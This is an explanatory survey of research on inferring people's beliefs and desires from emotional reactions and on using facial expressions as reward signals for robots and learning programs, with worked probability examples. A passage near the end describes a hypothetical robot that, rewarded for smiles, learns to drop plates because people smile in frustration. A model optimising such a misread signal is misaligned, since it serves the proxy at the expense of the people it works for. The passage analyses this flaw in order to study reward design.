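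P(belief, desire | emotion, outcome) ∝ P(emotion | outcome, belief, desire) × P(belief, desire).

This applies Bayes' rule to an observation model for reactions, but the person's beliefs are now inferred rather than treated as known context.

Suppose a robot brings someone tea, and she either smiles or keeps a neutral face. The robot does not know whether she wanted tea or whether she expected it, so it gives each of the four combinations a probability of 25 percent. The chances of a smile in this table are invented, and the last two columns follow from them by Bayes' rule.

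| The tea was | Chance of a smile | Probability after a smile | Probability after a neutral face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted and unexpected | 80% | 50% | 8% |
| Wanted and expected | 40% | 25% | 25% |
| Unwanted and unexpected | 30% | 19% | 29% |
| Unwanted and expected | 10% | 6% | 38% |

A smile raises the probability that she wanted the tea from 50 to 75 percent. A neutral face lowers it from 50 to 33 percent, even though 60 percent of wanted and expected outcomes produce a neutral face. The whole drop comes from the "wanted and unexpected" row, because the probability that she both wanted and expected the tea stays at 25 percent.

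The robot could interpret the neutral face better if it also knew what she expected. The probability that she wanted the tea would be 40 percent if she expected it and only 22 percent if she did not. The starting probabilities also matter. A robot that has served someone well for months should start with a high probability that she both wanted and expected the tea, say 70 percent, with 10 percent for each of the other three combinations. A neutral face would then lower the probability that she wanted the tea only from 80 to 73 percent. If the robot went back to equal odds each morning, it would take every neutral face to mean that she probably had not wanted the tea.

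### Reading a face before and after the news

In *Rational Inference of Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Expressions*, Wu, Baker and colleagues (2017) tested how well people can infer what someone believes and wants from their facial expression. In the first experiment, participants read about Grace, who hears that a plane has crashed on a route her co-worker John often flies. Grace wants John either to live or to die, and believes either that he was on the plane or that he was on a different, safe flight. Participants learned whether John survived, saw a photograph of Grace's reaction, and rated how plausible each of the four combinations of desire and belief was.

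The researchers chose the faces by a rule. Grace looked pleased if she got what she wanted and displeased if she did not, with some surprise blended in if she had expected something else. The "right" answer is therefore the combination they used to build the face, not a measurement of a real person's feelings.

They compared the answers with a Bayesian model that multiplies the same kinds of probabilities as in the tea example. Separate groups of people supplied those probabilities by rating how plausible each combination was beforehand and how well each face would fit it. The researchers did not fit the model to the answers it had to predict. Later experiments varied whether participants also saw Grace's face before she learned the outcome, and whether Grace caused the outcome herself.

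| Experiment | Grace's role | Faces shown | Conditions in which people picked out the right desire and belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hears the news | After the outcome | 2 of 8 |
| 2a | Hears the news | Before and after | 8 of 8 |
| 2b, with unblended faces | Hears the news | Before and after | 11 of 12 |
| 3 | Causes the outcome | After the outcome | 4 of 8 |
| 4 | Causes the outcome | Before and after | 5 of 8 |

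In Experiment 1, people worked out what Grace wanted in all eight conditions. They correctly identified her belief in only two, where she had both wanted and expected what happened. One of those two successes may have been luck, because when Grace was pleased that John had died, people tended to think she had expected it whether or not she looked surprised.

The participants had not overlooked the surprise, since another group, who saw the faces without the story, could detect it about as well as other emotions. Wu and colleagues suggest that people may have taken the surprise as a sign of stronger happiness or sadness rather than as a clue to what Grace had believed. The people who supplied the model's probabilities also largely ignored surprise when they judged which faces fitted which beliefs, so the model made the same mistakes as the participants, and its predictions correlated with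 their ratings at 0.95. The correlation shows that people reason backwards consistently from their own theory of emotion, but it is not evidence that the theory is true.

An observer who also sees someone's face before the outcome can tell what they expected without interpreting surprise. Suppose Grace looks happy when she learns that John survived, which shows that she wanted him to live. If she looked unhappy while she waited for the news, she must have expected him to be dead, so she believed he was on the plane that crashed. If she looked happy while she waited, she believed he was safe.

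A robot clearing a table could use the same logic. If a person frowns as the arm moves towards her glass, and her face relaxes when it picks up a plate instead, she probably wants to keep her drink and thought the robot was about to take it. The robot could infer much less from the relaxed face alone. People often react in anticipation, so a camera might record both expressions.

In Experiment 2b, people failed to interpret Grace's reaction correctly only when she had wanted John to die, thought he was safe, and looked merely surprised when he died. They may think anybody would look surprised at a death, although they interpreted the surprise correctly when Grace had wanted John to live.

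Younger children do not yet make full use of a change in someone's expression between anticipating an event and seeing it. Wu and Schulz (2017), in *Inferring Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Reactions to Anticipated and Observed Events*, tested 122 children with an average age of five. When the character's expression changed between pleasant and unpleasant, the older children worked out both what she wanted and what she believed, but the younger ones did not. When her expression stayed the same, the children worked out her desire but not consistently her belief. Adults worked out both in every condition.

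Inferring an expectation is much easier when the desire is obvious. *People form and use inferences based purely on others' simple affective responses* describes four preregistered experiments in which 783 participants watched two hypothetical players report how good or bad they felt about lottery results, and correctly inferred which player had expected more. A player who wants money, wins a fair amount and is still unhappy was presumably hoping for more. This inference reverses the happiness equation, working out the expectation from the prize and the feeling. Participants also rated players with high expectations as less fair and less likable. They shared less with these players when sharing was voluntary, but offered them more when the player could reject the offer.

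### When the person caused the outcome

In Experiments 3 and 4, Grace finds an unlabelled container of white powder at a chemical factory and puts some in John's coffee. She wants him either to live or to die, and thinks the powder is either sugar or poison. Her action is the same every time, but it makes sense only if she wants John dead and thinks the powder is poison, or wants him to live and thinks it is sugar.

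When Grace's belief and desire together made sense of her action, people could identify both from a single face. They inferred what she wanted from her expression, then what she must have believed from her action. In the other four conditions, the same reasoning led them to wrong conclusions. In one, Grace wanted John to live, thought the powder was poison, and looked happy and surprised when he survived. People correctly inferred that she wanted him to live, but wrongly inferred that she had thought the powder was sugar. Wu and colleagues found the same pattern when they replaced the photographs with six-second films of an actor who had chosen his own expressions.

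Even when people saw both faces, they often still assumed that Grace had acted sensibly. In Experiment 4, her action did not fit her desire and belief in four conditions, and people identified the right combination of desire and belief in only one of them. In another, they could not tell any of the four combinations apart, so they could not tell even what she wanted.

People sometimes knowingly act against what they want, for instance under threat or because of an addiction. Suppose a smoker who is trying to quit lights a cigarette and looks miserable. An observer who assumes she must have had a good reason will explain away her expression. Machine learning methods that treat behaviour as nearly rational could make the same error. Recording the person's expression helps only if the system gives it enough weight to outweigh the evidence from the action.

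Wu and colleagues also tested simpler models. When the model used only the action, its correlation with people's answers fell to between 0.09 and 0.53, depending on the experiment. Using only the emotional reactions gave correlations of 0.84 in Experiment 3 and 0.89 in Experiment 4. They then trained a regression to predict people's answers directly from whether Grace acted, whether John lived, and how happy, sad or surprised she looked. On conditions left out of training, its typical correlation was 0.58, compared with 0.96 for the Bayesian model. This is some evidence for explicitly modelling the causes of a reaction, but the regression had only 33 conditions to learn from, and a more flexible method with thousands of examples might do much better.

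The participants had an easier task than a robot would, because the story specified the two desires and two beliefs Grace might have. People also don't always look pleased when they get what they want. Someone who gets it by harming another person may show remorse.

### From one choice to twenty emotions

A happy face in these experiments meant roughly that Grace got what she wanted. Real reactions are more varied. Envy and guilt, for example, are both unpleasant, but they suggest different things about what a person cares about. *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* (Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2023) presents a model of how observers predict twenty emotions, including joy, relief and contempt.

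The setting is "Split or Steal", the final game of a British television show. Two players, Arthur and Bella, each secretly choose whether to split or steal a pot of money. If both split, each gets half. If only one steals, that player takes everything. If both steal, neither gets anything. Before choosing, they promise each other in front of the audience that they will split.

The model has three modules. The first infers what Arthur wants and expects from his choice, by a method called inverse planning. It begins with a rule for how a player would choose if his motives were known, and then uses Bayes' rule to go from the choice to the motives. In a simplified form, the value Arthur places on a choice is

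Σ P(Bella's choice) × [w1 × money − w2 × lead − w3 × deficit],

where the sum runs over Bella's two options. The lead is how much more Arthur gets than Bella, and the deficit is how much less. The weights describe how much he cares about money, how much he dislikes coming out ahead of her, and how much he dislikes falling behind. The higher the value of a choice, the more likely he is to make it, by the same kind of exponential formula as in the Bradley-Terry model.

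Suppose the pot is 100,000 dollars and Arthur thinks there is a 60 percent chance that Bella will split. If he cares only about money, splitting is worth 0.6 × 50 = 30 (in thousands) and stealing is worth 0.6 × 100 = 60, so he steals. Now suppose he also dislikes ending up ahead of Bella or behind her, with a weight of 1 on money (w1), 0.6 on being ahead (w2) and 0.1 on being behind (w3). Splitting is then worth 30 − 0.4 × 10 = 26 and stealing 0.6 × (100 − 60) = 24, so he slightly prefers to split. If he minds falling behind more, with w3 at 0.3, splitting drops to 18 and he steals again. An observer who sees Arthur split can therefore infer that he probably cares about fairness and expects Bella to split. If he steals, he may be greedy or just afraid of being cheated.

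In the full model, Arthur also cares about his reputation. He predicts what the audience would infer about his motives from each choice, and he prefers to look fair. The model computes his prediction by running a smaller copy of the same inference within his decision. Houlihan and colleagues asked people to judge players' motives from a single choice, and these judgements closely resembled the model's.

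The second module computes appraisals from these motives once Arthur learns what Bella did. It calculates the achieved utility, which is how much he values the result, and the prediction error. It also calculates two counterfactuals, which are how he would have fared if he had chosen differently and how he would have fared if Bella had. If Arthur splits and Bella steals, he gets nothing, though he expected $30,000 on average. In that case, he would have had $50,000 if she had split. If he had stolen, he would still have had no money, but he would not have ended up $100,000 behind her. The model makes these calculations for money, fairness and reputation, which gives it 19 appraisals in all.

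The third module computes each emotion's intensity from a weighted sum of appraisals. The researchers estimated the weights from 554 observers' predictions about players in eight games each, using a method that pushes most of the weights towards zero so that each emotion depends on only a few appraisals. Gratitude, for example, rises with the money a player wins and with how far it exceeds her expectations. It also rises when her opponent could have taken advantage of her but did not.

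### Why money was not enough

Houlihan and colleagues tested the model against predictions from another 1,512 observers. They measured agreement with a coefficient that equals 1 when two sets of numbers are identical, and the full model scored 0.85. A version that used only the money won and the monetary prediction error scored 0.66. It predictably did badly on envy, guilt, gratitude and respect, but also on joy. For a pot of a given size, observers predicted about as much joy for a player who split and took half as for one who stole and took it all.

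Among players who left with nothing, observers also expected more envy and contempt from those who had split and been cheated, and more guilt from those who had tried to steal. A reward function based only on money would assign both outcomes the same value.

The comparison somewhat overstates the importance of social motives, because the money-only version also left out the counterfactuals about money. Some of the drop from 0.85 to 0.66 may have come from removing what a player could have won, rather than from removing fairness and reputation. The results for joy and for players who won nothing do not depend on that comparison.

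In another version, Houlihan and colleagues kept the social motives but did not let the model infer anything about them from the player's choice. This version scored 0.76 and did noticeably worse on surprise, relief and envy. It could not capture the surprise of a player who splits and loses, because it did not infer that people who split usually expect the other player to split too.

A personal robot would need to predict how a particular person's reaction differs from the average, and the model did less well at this. The 1,512 observers saw a photograph of each player and a short description such as "Software engineer at Google". The researchers gave the model other people's judgements of what each player cared about. Those people thought the engineer minded being taken advantage of more than a city council member did, and both the model and the observers predicted that he would feel more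 envy when cheated. But across twenty players, the correlation between predicted and actual differences from the average player was only 0.47. Observers disagreed among themselves about many of these differences, which rested on stereotypes about a face and a job.

### Observers' theories and people's feelings

All of these scores compare a model's output with observers' judgments. Houlihan and colleagues state that they model people's intuitive theory of emotion and did not test whether it is accurate. Nobody asked real contestants how they felt. If observers overestimate how guilty people feel after stealing, a model that matches them perfectly will overestimate it too. A robot that used such a model to infer what people want from their reactions might judge someone who looked cheerful after stealing to be unusually callous, even if most people who steal are cheerful afterward.

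Some evidence suggests the theory is at least partly right. In *Affective Cognition* (2015), an earlier study, people predicted how players would feel after a gamble. Ong and colleagues report that in this study and related work, people expected feelings to depend on the prediction error as well as the prize, which matches what players themselves say in experiments on happiness. People also expected players to feel worse after narrowly missing a better prize. Houlihan and colleagues cite a classifier that was given people's ratings of 6,000 real-life events on 25 appraisals. It picked the emotion the person had reported, out of 14 options, for 51 percent of the events. Random guessing would have been right about 7 percent of the time, so knowing the appraisals helps a lot in predicting the emotion, though often not enough to get it right.

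Ong and colleagues describe two ways in which an observer's appraisal can differ from the person's own. The observer may be wrong about what the person wanted or believed, as Bob would be if he thought Sally already knew about her review. Or he may think the wrong features of the event matter to her, for example because he applies the norms of his own culture. Observing more reactions may correct a mistake about her beliefs, but it will not correct a mistaken assumption about which features matter if the model includes no others.

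Observers also differ in how they combine a face with the situation, and they often do not combine the two fully, as the title of *Face and context integration in emotion inference is limited and variable* indicates. A designer who wants a machine to interpret people as humans do would therefore have to choose which humans it should copy.

### Self-interest and concern for others

People have particular trouble inferring how much someone cares about others. *Disentangling Social and Material Preferences from Emotional Expressions* (2026) describes a 323-participant experiment based on the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other accepts or rejects it. The division covered several issues, so agents could value some more than others. Participants saw how strongly agents reacted to different divisions, and estimated what the agents valued and how they weighed their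 own share against the other player's.

The participants inferred the agents' material preferences about as well as the reactions allowed, and were less accurate when the reactions fit several possible preferences. Their estimates of social preferences corresponded only weakly to a Bayesian model's and clustered near the middle of the scale. People may assume that nearly everyone is moderately fair and need a lot of evidence to change their minds. The way the experiment measured their answers could also have pulled the estimates towards the middle.

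The two kinds of preference are hard to separate. Suppose an agent's smile grows by 2 points for every extra gold bar he gets, and each bar he gets is one that his partner loses. He might value a bar at 2 and not care about his partner, or he might value it at 3 and feel 1 point worse for each bar his partner loses. Both explanations predict the same smile for every division of the gold, so seeing more divisions would not help. An observer would need to see his face when his own share stayed the same and only his partner's changed.

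This matters for a household robot whenever one family member gives something up for another. A father who looks content when the robot gives his daughter the last slice of cake may dislike cake or may enjoy seeing her eat it. If engineers trained the robot on human observers' guesses about such cases, and those guesses also clustered near the middle, the robot would learn that selfish and generous people are much alike.

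### What a machine would need

To use reverse appraisal, a machine would first need a description of the event from the person's point of view, including what she could see and what else might have happened. In "Split or Steal", two choices and the size of the pot are enough. Houlihan and colleagues acknowledge that the relevant features of most real social situations are harder to identify. Current AI models that interpret images and language could probably supply much of this description, but the robot's camera would miss earlier events, such as what the person heard on the phone that morning.

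The machine would also need a list of possible combinations of wants and beliefs. Wu and colleagues gave their participants four. Ten yes-or-no questions about what someone wants and ten about what she believes would give about a million. Most of these would predict the same reaction to any one event, so the machine would have to carry its probabilities forward from one event to the next to work out a reward function that explains all the reactions.

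It would also have to recognise the expression. Ong and colleagues point out that many models, including the one by Wu and colleagues, assume that observers do this perfectly. In the tea example, suppose the camera mistakes a smile for a neutral face, or the reverse, one time in five. An apparent smile then raises the probability that the person wanted the tea to 64 percent instead of 75.

The machine would still need the probabilities in the observation model. Observers can easily rate them, but a machine that used the ratings from Wu and colleagues' first experiment would ignore surprise, as the raters did. Measuring real reactions would avoid this, but researchers would need to know what people expected as well as what they wanted, and include people who keep a straight face when pleased. In his doctoral thesis, Houlihan (2022) argues that machines will need causal models with inferred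 appraisals to approach human emotional intelligence. Such a model would also need this kind of data before a robot could use it to infer what its owner wants.

Most attempts to build such systems have been limited to games and simulations. *Bayesian Model of the Social Effects of Emotion in Decision making* is an early proposal for artificial agents that consider one another's emotions when making decisions. Other researchers have programmed simulated agents to compute their own appraisals and infer those of other agents, but according to Houlihan and colleagues, nobody had compared these simulations with human judgements as of 2023.

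A more recent model does have such a comparison. Terada, de Melo and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Model of Mind Reading from Decisions and Emotions*, infer how much a player cares about others from both choices and expressions. They describe the player's attitude by an angle θ, and the value of an outcome to the player is

cos θ × own payoff + sin θ × other's payoff.

The game is a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better in any single round by exploiting the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if neither does. An angle represents how a player weighs the two payoffs. At 0 degrees she cares only about her own, and at 45 degrees she weighs both equally. Joy after mutual cooperation suggests an angle near 45 degrees, while regret suggests that she wishes she had exploited her partner.

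The researchers applied the model to existing data from 711 people, each of whom had played 20 rounds against a counterpart with preset expressions. In one game, the participant had heard bad things about the counterpart, so the model's estimate started near 0 degrees. Two rounds of cooperation and joy raised it. It fell when the participant exploited the counterpart, who looked angry, and rose again when the counterpart exploited the participant and showed regret. After 20 rounds, it was 41 degrees.

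Across all participants, the model's angle correlated at 0.36 with their final rating of the counterpart's reputation, and its predicted chance of cooperation in the last round correlated at 0.42 with the chance they expected. These correlations are far below the 0.95 in Wu and colleagues' experiments, but the test was harder. Terada and colleagues derived the probability of each expression from theory, without asking people for ratings, and predicted the judgements of individuals who might ignore the faces or misunderstand them.

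They did not check those probabilities against self-reports or physiological measurements, which they list as a limitation. The counterpart's expressions could not serve as a check because the experimenters had set them to follow the patterns the model assumes. The model therefore started with the right rule for interpreting its counterpart's face, but nobody can give a robot such a rule for interpreting its owner's face.

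## Treating a facial expression as a reward

Engineers who want a machine to learn from people's faces have usually assumed that a smile counts as positive and a frown as negative, ignoring what the people expected or believed. Some fix the numbers in advance, for example at +1 and −1. Others fit the rule to data by filming a trainer as she presses one button to approve of what the machine does and another to disapprove. A program then learns which faces go with which button.

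Using the fixed rule as an observation model means assuming that people smile more often when they like what the machine has done than when they dislike it, regardless of the circumstances. When the passenger smiled with relief at a one-hour delay, the rule would have rewarded the airline's software for the delay.

### Smiling on purpose

In an early experiment described in *Affect and Learning*, Broekens (2007) trained a simulated robot to find food in a maze. The robot earned 10 points for food and nothing for walls or paths. A person wearing nine blue stickers, which let a camera track their nose, mouth and eyebrows, watched the robot on a screen. A smile added 0.5 points to the robot's reward in one version of the experiment and 2 in the others, and a fearful expression subtracted the same amount.

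The robot found the food in fewer steps while the observer was reacting. When the reactions stopped, it gradually lost this advantage because it went on learning from the food alone. Another version of the robot also learned to predict the observer's reaction from its own surroundings. It used this prediction as a reward after the observer stopped reacting, and it kept its advantage.

Broekens points out that buttons would have worked just as well for the robot, and that it is unsurprising that an extra reward halfway to the food would help. The observer knew what a smile would do and smiled for that reason, so this was explicit teaching rather than implicit feedback. Broekens limited the feedback to one square of the maze because two hours of smiling at a screen left people with burning eyes and sore faces.

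TAMER, by Knox and Stone, is the best known of the earlier methods for teaching a machine through button presses. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020) describes it in detail. A trainer watches a program and presses a key to mark its behaviour as good or bad. The program learns to predict her feedback for each action in each state, then takes the action with the highest predicted feedback. The original version predicts only the next piece of feedback, which is reasonable if the trainer already considers where an action will lead.

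People take time to react, so TAMER divides the credit for each key press among the actions that came before it. An action's share is the probability that the trainer was responding to it:

credit = ∫ f(x) dx,

where f is the probability density of her reaction time, and the integral covers the reaction times that would link the press to that action. Suppose a program acts every half second, and its trainer is equally likely to take any time between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds to respond. Two actions fall in that window, so a press worth +1 counts as +0.5 for each. For a smile, the program would have to use the much longer window of facial reactions, which starts before the event, and so give some of the credit to actions it has not yet taken.

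Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018), in *DQN-TAMER*, combined TAMER with ordinary reinforcement learning. Their program keeps two estimates for each action: Q, the total task reward it can expect from then on, and H, the feedback it expects from the trainer. It picks the action with the highest value of

a × Q + b × H.

Both weights, a and b, start at 1, but b is multiplied by 0.9999 at every step. After 10,000 steps it is down to 0.37, and eventually only the task reward matters.

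Most of the experiments used simulated trainers that gave +1 when the program moved closer to its goal and −1 when it did not. Adding this feedback to the task reward sped up learning when the feedback arrived immediately, but not when it usually arrived a step or two late. The program with two estimates did best, even when the feedback stopped after 30 attempts at the task.

The researchers also ran a demonstration in which a camera filmed a real person's face while a small robot car explored a maze. A classifier sorted each expression into one of eight categories. Happiness counted as +1, and anger, contempt, disgust, fear and sadness counted as −1. The classifier got the sign wrong about 15 percent of the time. The car still learned the maze, though Arakawa and colleagues do not report how quickly.

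Random errors of this kind do limited damage. Suppose the trainer smiles at every good move and scowls at every bad one, and the classifier reverses 15 percent of her reactions. A good move then earns an average reward of 0.85 − 0.15 = +0.7, and a bad move earns −0.7. The car needs more examples, but it will still learn to prefer good moves.

A mistaken rule would also do little lasting harm, because the weight on the trainer's face fades. But this fading means the car cannot permanently learn anything from her face that the task reward leaves out. If she scowled whenever the car drove near her sleeping cat, it would still eventually take the shortest route, even if that route passed near the cat.

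### Learning what a face means from button presses

Veeriah, Pilarski and Sutton (2016), in *Face valuing*, treated the face as a prediction of future reward, not as a reward. Their task was based on prosthetic arms, which need a suitable grip for each object. On a screen, a program chose a grip and moved towards an object. A user who disliked the grip pressed a button, which deducted 5 points from the program and sent it back to choose again. There were no other rewards.

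The program observed only the positions of 23 points on the user's eyebrows and mouth, ten times a second. It learned how much total reward to expect from each action for a given facial expression. If the user usually pressed the button once after the program moved forward despite an unhappy face, moving forward at such a face would have a value of about −5. The program learned to keep switching grips until the user looked pleased, and only then to move.

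This design does not assume that smiles are good, so a user could train the program just as well by smiling in disapproval and raising her eyebrows in approval, as long as she was consistent.

In the hardest test, the program chose among five grips, and each object appeared only once. Over 15 objects, it needed an average of 137 button presses, compared with 624 for a program that did not use facial expressions. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the other program, which received only an identification number for each object, so nothing it learned about one object could help with the next. With only two grips, the program without facial expressions did better.

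All the results came from one trained user, whom the researchers had asked to be as expressive as possible. The program could not see the objects, so it never learned which grip suited which object, and the user would have had to keep approving every grasp.

Li and colleagues studied ordinary people's facial expressions as a possible alternative to key presses, because trainers give a lot of feedback at first and very little later. At a science museum in Amsterdam, visitors aged 6 to 72 spent up to 15 minutes teaching a program to play a version of Super Mario Bros. The researchers kept the data from 498 of them. A camera filmed every trainer, but only the key presses affected the program. The researchers falsely told some trainers that their expressions would count too. Some trainers saw a leaderboard that ranked their program against those of friends or relatives in the same room.

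A neural network then used two seconds of video, one before a key press and one after, to predict which key the trainer had pressed. The researchers always tested it on people whose faces were not in the training data. Random guesses would have been right about half the time.

| What trainers were told or shown | Correct on approval | Correct on disapproval | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys only | 62% | 69% | 66% |
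| Told that expressions count | 65% | 73% | 70% |
| Leaderboard | 75% | 70% | 73% |
| Told that expressions count, and leaderboard | 79% | 75% | 78% |

The 66 percent in the first row is probably the best guide to everyday life, since those trainers had no reason to perform for the camera or to compete. Trainers who thought their expressions counted moved their mouths more, and the leaderboard made almost the whole face more active. The leaderboard may also have given trainers more reason to be pleased when Mario did well.

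Li and colleagues then replayed the training sessions with the network's guesses in place of the key presses. In the first three conditions, the program learned only a little more than it did from random feedback. In the fourth, it scored about 10 points, compared with about 20 when every guess was correct. Finishing a level earns 100 points, so neither program can have finished many levels. The score is an imperfect measure of success, though, because once Mario could run to the right, the trainers began to teach him things like picking up mushrooms, which earn no points.

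The replay used faces only from moments when the trainer pressed a key. Without key presses, a program would also have to work out which expressions were feedback. But the replay was harder than live training in one respect. The trainers had watched a program that learned from their key presses, so they could not correct the mistakes that wrong guesses would have caused.

### Smiles as a guide to exploration

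In *Modeling Affect-based Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration and Learning*, Zadok, McDuff and Kapoor (2019) used smiles that people did not intend as feedback. Five people each drove around a simulated maze for about 11 minutes, told only to explore, while a webcam recorded their faces. A neural network trained on about 64,000 video frames learned to predict from the view ahead how likely a driver was to be smiling. The software that detected the smiles was fairly accurate. Its output correlated at 0.85 with human coders' judgements on similar videos.

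A simulated car then used the predicted smiles to steer, treating a smile as a sign of a promising place to go. Its policy, copied from a human driver, gave a probability f to each of five steering angles. To each probability, the researchers added six times h, the smile that the network predicted for the view in that direction, and the car took the angle with the highest f + 6h.

They let each version of the car drive for 2,000 seconds and put it back at a random place after every collision. For comparison, they tried a reward that imitated the body's stress response.

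| Policy | Average drive | Area covered per drive | Area covered per second | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied from a human driver | 53 s | 727 m² | 13.8 m² | 38 |
| Copied, plus predicted smiles | 80 s | 1,059 m² | 13.3 m² | 27 |
| Copied, plus predicted stress | 88 s | 953 m² | 10.9 m² | 23 |

Zadok and colleagues conclude that the smiles improved exploration. But the car covered slightly less area per second with the smiles than without them, so it covered more area per drive only because it took longer to crash. Perhaps drivers smile more when the road ahead is open, and the researchers did not test whether a network that predicted open space would have worked as well. They also chose the factor of 6 because it did best in the same kind of test.

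They also say they were not trying to model why people smile. The drivers were reacting to their own driving, and a person who enjoys speeding down a ramp herself may not want her taxi to speed down it.

### Drawings that make people smile

In *Learning via social awareness*, Jaques, McCleary and colleagues (2018) tested more directly whether spontaneous expressions contain information about preferences. They used people's reactions to improve Sketch RNN, a neural network that draws simple pictures of things such as cats, crabs and rhinoceroses.

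In a pilot study, seven people viewed a total of 30 sketches and rated their quality while software measured the viewers' facial expressions. Higher ratings went with more contentment (a correlation of 0.58) and amusement (0.55), both of which involve smiling. Lower ratings went with more concentration (−0.58), which involves frowning, and more sadness (−0.41). Contentment accounted for about a third of the variation in ratings, but with only 30 data points, its true correlation with ratings could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.8.

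The researchers then recorded the faces of 28 people as they looked at 334 sketches, and trained the system as follows.

1. Sketch RNN had already learned to compress a drawing into 128 numbers and to turn such a list of numbers back into a drawing. The researchers gave it random lists and collected the drawings.
2. They showed these drawings to people and measured the average strength of each expression while a person looked at a drawing, relative to that person's usual expression.
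3. A second network learned to predict these reactions from the 128 numbers.
4. A third network learned to change a random list into one with a better predicted reaction, meaning more amusement and contentment and less concentration and sadness. It also learned how much of the original list to keep.
5. Sketch RNN drew a picture from the changed list.

The second network had fewer than 70 examples for each kind of object. Jaques and colleagues think this was enough because 128 numbers are a compact description of a drawing.

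The researchers evaluated the result in two double-blind tests. In one, 76 people viewed 536 sketches from the original and the improved system in random order. All the expressions changed in the intended direction, but only the increase in amusement and the decrease in sadness were statistically significant. In the other, 79 people saw pairs of sketches and preferred the improved system's sketch 62 percent of the time (2,843 choices to 1,770). In the Bradley-Terry model, this corresponds to an average difference in reward of about 0.47.

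This is good evidence that the expressions contained some information about preferences, because the final judges made explicit comparisons and the system had learned only from faces. The paper also suggests that learning from people's satisfaction could make AI safer, which is a much larger claim. Even with sketches, it is unclear what the system learned to produce. Its cats had larger, smiling faces, and people may smile back at a smiling cat whether or not they think it is well drawn.

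Jaques and colleagues report several misleading reactions. One user smiled broadly at a drawing that was no better than a scribble. Others smiled at the idea of an AI making drawings, or at their own faces, which the app displayed. Measuring each expression relative to the person's usual one corrects for a smile that lasts the whole session, but not for a burst of laughter at one bad drawing of a rhinoceros. Someone who laughs at a bad drawing may well enjoy it but would not necessarily choose it over a good one.

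People also looked sadder as they saw more sketches (a correlation of 0.25) and appeared to concentrate less (−0.16). The system treated both sadness and concentration as bad signs, so the same sketch shown later would tend to score worse on sadness and better on concentration. Showing sketches in random order stops this from favouring either system in a test, but a household robot cannot randomise the events of someone's day.

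### Whether faces reveal emotions

A machine can learn little about people's preferences from their faces unless faces reveal feelings, even if people always feel better about what they prefer. Psychologists test whether faces reveal feelings by measuring reliability and specificity. An expression is reliable if people usually make it when they feel a certain emotion, and specific if they seldom make it otherwise. If people smiled only when they were happy, but in only one happy moment out of ten, smiles would be perfectly specific but very unreliable. A robot could then take every smile as a sign that its owner was happy, but it would miss most of what its owner liked.

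Barrett and colleagues question whether the research is strong enough to support technology companies' attempts to read emotions from faces. They reviewed more than 1,000 published findings, according to *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report* (2019), from the Child Emotion Lab, which is a co-author's laboratory. They found that typical studies miss how much people vary in expressing and interpreting emotions in real life, where a smile can express different emotions in different situations.

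*Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* analyses photographs of actors who posed in response to detailed scenarios covering 13 categories of emotion. The actors, who might be expected to be more consistent than other people, portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with at least moderate reliability and specificity. This mildly supports a rule that rewards smiles but counts against one that punishes scowls, because anger was not among the three.

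The older view is that each basic emotion has a typical expression, which people vary or conceal because of manners, culture or a wish to control their feelings. *When You're Smiling* describes consistent evidence for this view. There is also evidence that faces reveal more than six emotions. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* analysed 45,231 videos of people's reactions and found 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish emotional experiences. Straulino, Scarpazza and Sartori (2023), in *What is missing in the study of emotion expression?*, say the question is still debated and add that people also express emotions with the rest of their bodies.

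Much of this disagreement makes no practical difference to someone designing a robot. If a guest hides a frown out of politeness, the robot's camera will not record one, whichever theory explains her behaviour. A pattern that is clear in tens of thousands of videos can also help little in interpreting one reaction. Suppose people smile in 30 percent of pleasant moments and 20 percent of unpleasant ones. A large study would easily detect the difference, but one smile would raise the probability that a moment was pleasant only from 50 to 60 percent.

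Barrett later took a stronger position. In Northeastern University's *Context reconsidered*, a summary of her later work, she argues that the psychological meaning of any single signal is "entirely relational", so it depends on context. If she is right, no fixed table of expressions and rewards could work everywhere, though a rule a program learned in one setting might still work there.

### Smiles of frustration

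A fixed rule that counts every smile as a reward fails worst when a smile means that something has gone wrong. Jaques and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Hoque and Picard, who compared acted with natural frustration and found that many people smile when their frustration is real.

Suppose that when a robot drops a plate, people smile 60 percent of the time and frown the other 40 percent. Under the fixed rule, dropping a plate earns an average of 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2. People may not react when the robot puts a plate away without trouble, so competent work earns 0 and the robot would learn to drop plates.

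More accurate software would make this worse. With a classifier that reversed 15 percent of reactions, like the one in the robot car, the average reward for dropping a plate would be only +0.14. Today's AI models can probably recognise expressions better than that 2018 classifier, but the rule gives a smile the wrong value, and collecting more smiles will not correct that.

Some designers avoid part of the problem by choosing a task in which the reaction is close to the goal. Li and colleagues mention robots that tell jokes and receive a reward based on the audience's laughter and smiles. People who listen to jokes mostly want to laugh, although some laughter may be polite. Li and colleagues also mention a robot that plays chess with children and tries to encourage them. Its reward was the change in a child's mood from before the encouragement to after it, so the robot got no credit for a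 good mood the child was already in. But the game itself can also change the child's mood, for example when she loses her queen.

A program that learns from button presses what a trainer's expressions mean can handle smiles of frustration, at least in the setting where it learned. If the trainer tends to smile just before she presses the button for disapproval, the program can learn that her smile is a bad sign. Li and colleagues warn that outside such a setting, someone might smile for many reasons unrelated to the machine. And without button presses, the program needs another way to find out whether she was pleased before it can learn what her smile meant.

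## Learning what reactions mean from tasks with known payoffs

Researchers can tell whether an observer was pleased, without asking her to press a button, by paying her according to how well a machine does. If she gains money when the machine succeeds and loses it when the machine fails, they know which events were good for her and can label the video of her face to match. Cui and colleagues used this idea to build a system called EMPATHIC. A neural network first learns a reaction mapping from recordings of paid observers. A program that does not know the payoffs then uses the mapping to learn a task from people's faces.

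### Paying people to care

Cui and colleagues recruited 17 people, mostly computer science students, to watch a simulated taxi drive around an 8-by-8 grid. In this game, called Robotaxi, the taxi earned $6 for picking up a passenger and lost $1 for hitting a roadblock or $5 for hitting a parked car. Each observer started with $12 in poker chips and paid $4 to hire a taxi for each of three sessions. After each session, the researchers added or removed chips according to the taxi's score. At the end, the observer exchanged the chips for a gift card.

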